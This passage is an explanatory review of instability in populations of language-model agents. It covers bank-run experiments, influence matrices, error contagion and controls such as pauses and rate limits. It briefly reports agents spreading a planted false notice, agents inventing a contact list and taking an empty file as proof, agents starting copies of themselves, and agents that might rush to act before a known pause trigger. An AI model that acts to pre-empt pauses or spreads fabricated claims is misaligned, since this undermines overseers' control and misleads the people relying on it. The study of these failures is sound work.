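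In the first two, withdrawing early destroys value. The bank holds little cash, so to cover withdrawals it has to sell investments for 0.85 each that would later be worth 1.131. Each unit withdrawn therefore costs the bank about 1.33 in future value but cancels a future debt of only 1.114. The bank becomes insolvent after withdrawals of about 8.5 of its 15 units.

Fu and colleagues compared this baseline with three ways for agents to commit. In the first, the bank, borrower or project founder pays agents to commit. In the second, the same party asks agents to commit but doesn't pay them. In the third, the participants form their own coalition. The table shows how many of 35 runs succeeded, five for each model.

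| Situation | No commitments | Paid | Unpaid | Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank survives | 8 | 19 | 25 | 26 |
| Borrower repays everyone | 6 | 18 | 22 | 20 |
| Project launches | 27 | 34 | 30 | 30 |

Payment was less effective than the unpaid arrangements in the first two situations, partly because the promised sums added to the bank's or borrower's debts. Timing also mattered, since 26 of the 29 baseline failures in debt rollover happened before any of the borrower's assets had matured. In the bank run, the average withdrawal probability rose towards 53 per cent without commitments, but stayed near 20 per cent among agents who remained outside a coalition. Commitments therefore seem to have reassured other agents as well as binding those who made them. However, the arrangements also gave agents more up-to-date information, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

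The high failure rates are weak evidence of how often real agents would cause a run. Fu and colleagues chose conditions in which cooperation succeeds but uncoordinated agents are likely to fail. They also reminded depositors in the instructions that heavy withdrawals may indicate higher risk. In every round, each agent stated a probability of withdrawing, and the program used it to draw the agent's action at random. If each depositor reported a constant 7 per cent, about 58 per cent of deposits would be gone after 12 rounds, enough to ruin the bank even if no depositor reacted to the others. The rising probabilities suggest that agents did react, but a version in which they couldn't see earlier withdrawals would show how much this added.

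Results differed greatly between models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash saved the bank in all five baseline runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.3-Flash never did. In debt rollover, DeepSeek failed all five times and Sonnet succeeded three times out of five. A model that failed all five runs could still have a true success rate of up to 43 per cent. The study did not vary the number of agents within a situation or mix models within a run, so it does not test the effect of population size or model diversity. Its bank runs resemble tipping between two outcomes, everyone staying or everyone leaving, more than chaos.

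### Shared exposure and shared stress

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) derives formulas for how much a population of agents can lose when its members share a weakness or respond to one another. The parameters are illustrative, and the simulations check the formulas, not the behaviour of actual agents.

Suppose each agent causes an average loss of 0.15 from its own independent mistakes, and a fault in a model that all the agents share adds a loss of 1 per agent in 3 per cent of periods. The average loss per agent is 0.18. Independent mistakes average out in a large population, but the shared fault does not. As the population grows, the average loss per agent in the worst 5 per cent of periods approaches 0.75.

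If each agent also adds a fraction λ of the others' average loss to its own, all losses grow by a factor of 1/(1 − λ). This is the contagion multiplier with λ in place of R. With λ = 0.6, the figure of 0.75 becomes 1.875. In a large population without a shared fault, the multiplier raises the average loss but doesn't create especially bad periods.

That changes if agents follow one another more closely under stress. Nagaraj and Lee consider agents that share no model and no fault. The agents' λ is 0.1 in normal periods and 0.6 in the 3 per cent of periods that are stressful. The average loss is 0.173 across all periods and 0.292 in the worst 5 per cent. Using different models would not remove the difference of about 0.12, because it comes from how the agents respond to one another.

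Splitting the population into separate domains, each with its own independent periods of stress, does reduce the excess, which fell in the simulation from 0.121 with one domain to 0.023 with 16 and 0.011 with 64. Nagaraj and Lee call this control "a weak one" because quadrupling the number of domains only about halves the excess. But 16 domains remove about four fifths of it. The greater weakness is the assumption of independence, because a market-wide panic would reach every domain at once and splitting would not help.

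Splitting works better against a fault that spreads from one agent to the next. With R = 2, an outbreak that takes hold reaches about 80 per cent of a connected population, but only 5 per cent if the population is split into 16 isolated groups and the outbreak starts in one of them. But the groups must be isolated in every respect. Separating their software and credentials does not contain an outbreak if agents can still persuade one another through messages between groups and those messages alone have an R above 1.

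The size of λ for real agents is uncertain. Nagaraj and Lee cite a 2025 experiment by Hansen and Lee in which language models took a herding test originally given to financial professionals. The models followed their own information 61 to 97 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 51 per cent for the professionals, which suggests a low λ. However, when told to maximise profit, the models began to follow the crowd when this was profitable. No experiment has yet tested whether λ rises under stress. If it does not, agents that share no model would not produce the excess losses.

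## Predicting and reducing instability in a real agent population

Predicting whether a deployed population will settle requires knowing its usual state, how strongly each agent influences the others, how far each agent moves before it looks at the others again, and how these change as agents join. Theorists can choose these values freely, but for agents built on language models, someone first has to decide what the quantities correspond to.

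### What the quantities could correspond to

| Quantity in the theory | Possible counterpart in language-model agents |
|---|---|
| Damping | Resets to the original instructions, checks against outside facts |
| Interaction strength | How far an agent's action shifts when one message or price it reads changes |
| Connectance | The share of other agents whose messages, files or tool use affect it |
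| Memory loss | Short contexts, summaries, deleted notes |
| Intensity of choice | How sharply the agent favours an option that has paid slightly better |
| Step length | How far the agent moves between two looks at the others (update frequency) |

Agents can also affect one another through a shared tool, without exchanging messages. Suppose a fraction f of all requests to a database fails and the agents resend every failed request until it succeeds. The total number of requests then grows by a factor of 1/(1 − f), which is about 1.1 when a tenth of them fail and 2 when half do. The failure rate rises with the load, so agents that hardly affect one another in a test under light load may affect one another strongly under heavy load.

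Some parameters in the theory correspond only loosely to features of real agents. Sampling temperature is only roughly the inverse of intensity of choice, because it randomises words rather than actions, and agents at temperature zero still switched back and forth in repeated games. Memory loss is gradual in the theory, but a full context drops its oldest text all at once, and notes saved to a file remain after every reset.

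A deeper problem is that agents that reason and communicate can change how they respond to each other. A selling agent may follow a rival's price for weeks, then stop at once when it reads a message saying that the rival's price feed is broken. Agents can also start copies of themselves, open new channels and rewrite their own notes, so the number of agents, their links and their responses may all change during a run. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes agents gradually changing their shared interpretation of a task although none of them made an initial error. One could in principle treat the rules by which agents respond as part of the system's state, but in practice any measurement of one agent's influence on another stays accurate only for a limited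 time.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, fitted two of these quantities to data. They planted one false statement, an outdated notice about moving a data source, in teams of language-model agents and recorded how many agents relied on it. In their model, an agent has some probability of adopting the error each time it reads a message containing it, and some probability of dropping it each round. Across four communication layouts, the fitted probability of adoption was between 0.37 and 0.92 and the probability of dropping the error was at most 0.025, so these teams had almost no damping. The fitted curves followed the data closely, but they used two adjustable numbers for each layout, so they describe past runs and don't yet forecast new ones.

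### Nudging one agent at a time

A more direct method is to shift each agent's action in turn, as in the test proposed earlier for measuring μ and σ. For example, with three selling agents at their usual prices, the experimenter raises agent A's price by 10 cents for one round and divides each agent's average response in the next round by 10 cents. This gives one column of an influence matrix, and repeating it with B and C gives the other two.

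If prices vary by about 2 cents between identical runs, 32 runs with the nudge and 32 without give each entry a standard error of 0.05. The undisturbed runs serve for every column, so three agents need 128 runs and 250 agents about 8,000. The experimenter should also try a nudge of twice the size. If the response doesn't double, the linear theory doesn't apply at that scale. Suppose the result is this:

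| Change next round in | Per dollar of change in A | Per dollar in B | Per dollar in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Each row adds up to 0.8. If all three prices are a dollar too high, they will all be 80 cents too high in the next round. As no entry is negative, no other pattern fades more slowly, so the spectral radius is 0.8. A dollar's rise in A's price alone becomes rises of 30, 20 and 30 cents for A, B and C, then 20, 21 and 22 cents, then about 17 cents each, and from there all three shrink by a fifth per round. (For a less tidy matrix, a computer can apply it repeatedly in the same way until the ratio between rounds stops changing.)

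Now add a fourth agent with the same kind of links. Each agent still keeps 0.3 of its own deviation and responds to every other agent with an average strength of 0.25, so the rows add up to 0.3 + 3 × 0.25 = 1.05. A collective price rise now grows by 5 per cent a round. What happens with more agents depends on the links:

| Agents | Every link stays at 0.25 on average | Each agent's total response to others stays at 0.5 | Links of random sign, typical size 0.25 |
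|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 1.05 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 2.55 | 0.80 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 25.05 | 0.80 | 2.79 |

The last column uses May's formula for large systems, so its values in the first rows are rough. We can't tell from the measurements on three agents which column applies.

The spectral radius also misses errors that grow in a single pass through the population. Suppose A influences B and B influences C, each with a strength of 2, and nobody influences A. The spectral radius is only 0.3, yet a one-dollar rise in A's price shifts C's price by four dollars two rounds later. The criterion used by Xie and colleagues has the same problem. It predicts that an error will spread if the probability of adopting it, multiplied by the network's spectral radius, is greater than the probability of dropping it. A chain that passes messages only forward has a spectral radius of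 zero, so the criterion never predicts spread there, but in their layered, chain-like layout the planted error reached 92 per cent of the agents.

The way the matrix is built can determine the result. *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) rescales each agent's outgoing links to sum to 1 before calculating a spectral radius. With the paper's settings, the spectral radius is 10 for every network in which each agent passes messages to another, however strong or weak the influence, and 1 for every network without loops. The spectral radius can therefore reveal loops, but it doesn't measure whether they amplify disturbances.

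In *Contagion Networks*, Liu (2026) measured a matrix of influences among three real agents. One copy of a DeepSeek model judged another's answers for 20 rounds, and Liu recorded how far the second copy's preferences among five reasoning styles moved. The six influences averaged 0.20. Liu calculated a spectral radius of 1.39 and concluded that preferences would cascade if all three agents judged one another. But Liu set every diagonal entry to 1, so any positive influence pushes the spectral radius above 1. With zeros on the diagonal, it is about 0.40. When coin tosses replaced the judges, the average influence was still 0.13. The same method then gives a spectral radius of about 1.27, so by Liu's criterion preferences would cascade even if the judging were random.

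### A model of collective hallucination

Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, applied the influence-matrix approach to hallucinations, which are false or unsupported claims that a language model presents as fact. Six agents running on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max answered 1,317 factual questions over five rounds, reading their neighbours' answers in between. If H is the list of the agents' hallucination rates, the model is

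H(t + 1) = P·H(t) + new errors,

where P is the influence matrix. Without new errors, hallucinations die out if the spectral radius of P is below 1.

The measured rates are reasonably reliable, since the automatic claim checker agreed with human annotators on about 93 per cent of a sample of 1,000 claims. They also change in the direction the theory suggests. In tests with planted false claims or a corrupted checker, the hallucination rate was 9.1 per cent when the agents were connected in a ring, 12.6 per cent when every agent read every other agent, and 13.9 per cent in a network with hubs. It rose from 9.4 per cent with three agents to 15.7 per cent with twelve.

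The evidence for the matrix itself is much weaker. Jamshidi never reports a measured P or its spectral radius, only a "reproduction number" equal to the average of P's row sums. That average can be below 1 even when the matrix contains a loop that amplifies, as it was for the five banks whose loans averaged 96 per cent of their equity. Hallucinations can also grow when the average is below 1. On the ring it was 0.86, and hallucinations grew by 18 per cent over the five rounds. This is consistent with the model, in which new errors arrive each round and the hallucination rate rises until errors disappear as fast as they arrive.

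The published hallucination rates don't match the reproduction number of 1.21 reported for the case where a corrupted checker accepted false claims. If new errors arrive at a constant rate and the agents are roughly alike, each round's rise in hallucinations should be 21 per cent larger than the one before. The actual rises were 2.3, 2.4, 1.5 and 1.3 percentage points, and they shrank as one would expect with a reproduction number of about 0.8. The reported amplification factor doesn't match the rates either. Jamshidi defines it as the last round's rate divided by the first's, which is 16.4 divided by 8.9, or 1.84, but the paper gives 1.45.

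A proper validation would estimate P from half of the questions, calculate the spectral radius, and predict how hallucinations grow on the other half. Until someone does this, the study is evidence that adding links and agents spreads more false claims, but not that the matrix can predict when they will spread.

### Early-warning signs

An operator who can't nudge the agents can still watch how the population recovers from ordinary disturbances. Recovery slows as the spectral radius approaches 1. If small random shocks keep arriving, their effects accumulate because each takes longer to fade, so the variance rises. For a single slow pattern with spectral radius r, the variance is 1/(1 − r²) times that of the shocks.

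| Spectral radius | Rounds for a disturbance to halve | Variance relative to the shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3 | 2.8 |
| 0.95 | 14 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 |

These signs appear only if the population approaches the boundary gradually. They won't appear before a model update that raises the radius from 0.8 to 1.2 overnight, or before a single large shock that pushes a stable population towards a different outcome. An operator may also miss the signs by monitoring the wrong number, such as an average price that stays steady while individual prices oscillate. In a population that overshoots, like the vans on two roads, deviations change sign each round, so a program that looks for slow drift will miss them.

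Reliable measurement takes longest when the population is close to instability, which is also when it is most urgent. At a radius of 0.99, successive rounds are so alike that 1,000 of them give about as much information about the variance as 10 independent rounds, so the variance estimate has an error of roughly 45 per cent.

False alarms also have simple explanations. Variance rises on a busy news day because the shocks are larger, even if the agents respond to one another as before. Recovery can slow because a tool is overloaded. An operator who monitors 1,000 quantities, each with a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm per day, will get about ten a day.

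*CASPIAN* (2026) proposes tracking the singular values of the influence matrix at every turn. The largest singular value is the greatest factor by which one round can magnify a disturbance, so unlike the spectral radius, it would register the growth along a chain. The proposed signal is growing influence together with a shrinking gap between the two largest singular values. This marks the start of a cascade, so it is closer to detection than to prediction.

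### Why ten agents say little about ten thousand

Reid and colleagues recommend starting with few agents and limited actions in a sandbox, then slowly adding complexity. This is a sensible precaution, but passing a small test isn't evidence about a much larger population.

In Jamshidi's figures, the reproduction number was 0.89, 1.08, 1.19 and 1.31 with 3, 6, 9 and 12 agents. A curve that grows with the logarithm of the number of agents and one that grows as a power of that number both fit these values to within 0.04, but at 10,000 agents the first gives about 3.3 and the second about 8.5. A third curve could level off at 1.4.

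Small tests can also miss rare behaviour. If one agent in a thousand misreads its instructions in a harmful way, a test with ten agents has about a 1 per cent chance of including one, while a population of 10,000 will have about ten. Shared tools may have enough capacity for ten agents but not for 10,000. Small groups are also noisier, which can hide a slow collective drift.

Testing 10, 30 and 100 agents and using each result to predict the next would at least show whether the extrapolation works. Researchers can also measure how a single real agent responds to simulated versions of the messages it would receive in the full population. This avoids running 10,000 agents, although the simulated messages may differ from those that real agents would send.

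### Controls and how they backfire

Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators could require agents to pause or return to earlier strategies, limit the size and frequency of learning updates, and limit how many agents interact, possibly through charges like those for driving in a congested city. Reid and colleagues add many controls for the organisations that run agents. Who can apply a control depends on who governs the agents. A company that owns all of them can measure and change every link between them, and companies on a shared platform can agree on common rules. On the open internet, nobody can do either for the whole population.

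| Control | What it mainly changes |
|---|---|
| Rate limits | The largest response an agent can make in one round |
| Random staggering | The share of agents that react at the same time |
| Fewer links | Connectance |
| Separate domains | The number of agents that a disturbance can reach |
| Mixed models | The mean interaction and the correlation between choices |
| Slower or desynchronised updates | The learning rate, or the share of agents whose rules change together |
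| Outside checks | Damping |
| Pauses and reversion | The current state, but not the influence matrix |

Rate limits don't affect small disturbances, so they can't make an unstable state stable, but they do keep the resulting swings small. They can backfire if agents share the limit. Reid and colleagues describe a team with a common pool of credits for an online service, refilled daily. Each agent gains by using the credits freely, so the pool runs out early and every task stalls. The stalled tasks all restart when the pool refills, so the limit has synchronised agents that used to act at different times.

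Random staggering works well against overshooting. With 220 vans on the two roads, a deviation grew by a factor of 1.31 each day and changed sign. If a random half of the agents update each day, the factor becomes 1 − 0.5 × 2.31, or about −0.16, and the traffic settles. Staggering helps much less when agents reinforce one another. In the four-agent example, updating half of them at a time reduces the growth from 5 to 2.5 per cent a round but doesn't stop it. In a committee, staggering can be worse than having everyone answer at once, because later members see the earlier answers and may copy a mistake. For such votes, Reid and colleagues recommend initially hiding each agent's answer from the others.

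A common way to reduce the number of links is to route all communication through a coordinator. Twenty agents then need 19 links instead of 190, but the coordinator becomes a single point of failure. In one such team, Xie and colleagues found that an error planted in the coordinator reached every agent, while the same error planted in a worker reached under 10 per cent of them.

Dividing agents into separate domains does little against a panic that starts everywhere at once, and it also prevents agents in different domains from sharing spare capacity. Suppose two groups each have a server that can handle ten jobs. If one group has 14 jobs and the other has 6, a pooled system would complete all 20, but the separated system rejects four, and retrying those jobs adds to the load.

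Mixing models helps only if the added models behave differently in a useful way. In Jamshidi's tests without a defence, the hallucination rate was 8.8 per cent with six DeepSeek agents, 10.4 per cent with six Qwen agents and 14.8 per cent with six GPT-5.3 agents. A group with two of each had a rate of 11.8 per cent, slightly worse than the average of the three. Replacing four of the six DeepSeek agents to add diversity would therefore have raised the rate from 8.8 to 11.8 per cent. Reid and colleagues also describe a public experiment in which four agents, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic, spent days looking for a contact list that one of them had invented. Another had created an empty file with the list's name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed.

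An operator can slow updates by making them smaller or less frequent, and these can have opposite effects on stability. The follower and the contrarian with a strength of 1.5 were stable with steps shorter than about 0.6. If they update every 0.5 units of time and an operator tells them to update half as often, moving twice as far each time, they become unstable. Staggering model updates avoids changing every agent at once, but old and new versions then have to work together for a while, and they may interpret the same message differently.

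Outside checks add damping because they remove errors that agents would otherwise keep. Jamshidi's defence combined such checks with lower trust in unreliable agents and the removal of the worst ones, and it cut hallucinations from 11.8 to 7.2 per cent. When Jamshidi randomly altered 30 per cent of the checker's verdicts, the rate rose back to 11.9 per cent, and at 40 per cent it reached 14.2, worse than with no defence. More exploration also adds damping, though it lowers performance, as already described. However, Hammond and colleagues cite work by Leonardos and Piliouras in which a small change in exploration abruptly altered which outcomes existed and which were stable, with potentially unlimited losses for the agents.

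Pauses give people time to act, and reversion returns the agents to an earlier state. If agents know what triggers a pause, they may rush to act before it comes, so Reid and colleagues advise keeping the triggers secret. Requests can also pile up during the pause and arrive together when it ends. Reversion fails if the saved state already contains the error, or if it restores the agents but not their shared files. And unless someone changes the links or the agents' responses, the restored population has the same influence matrix and can leave its usual state again.
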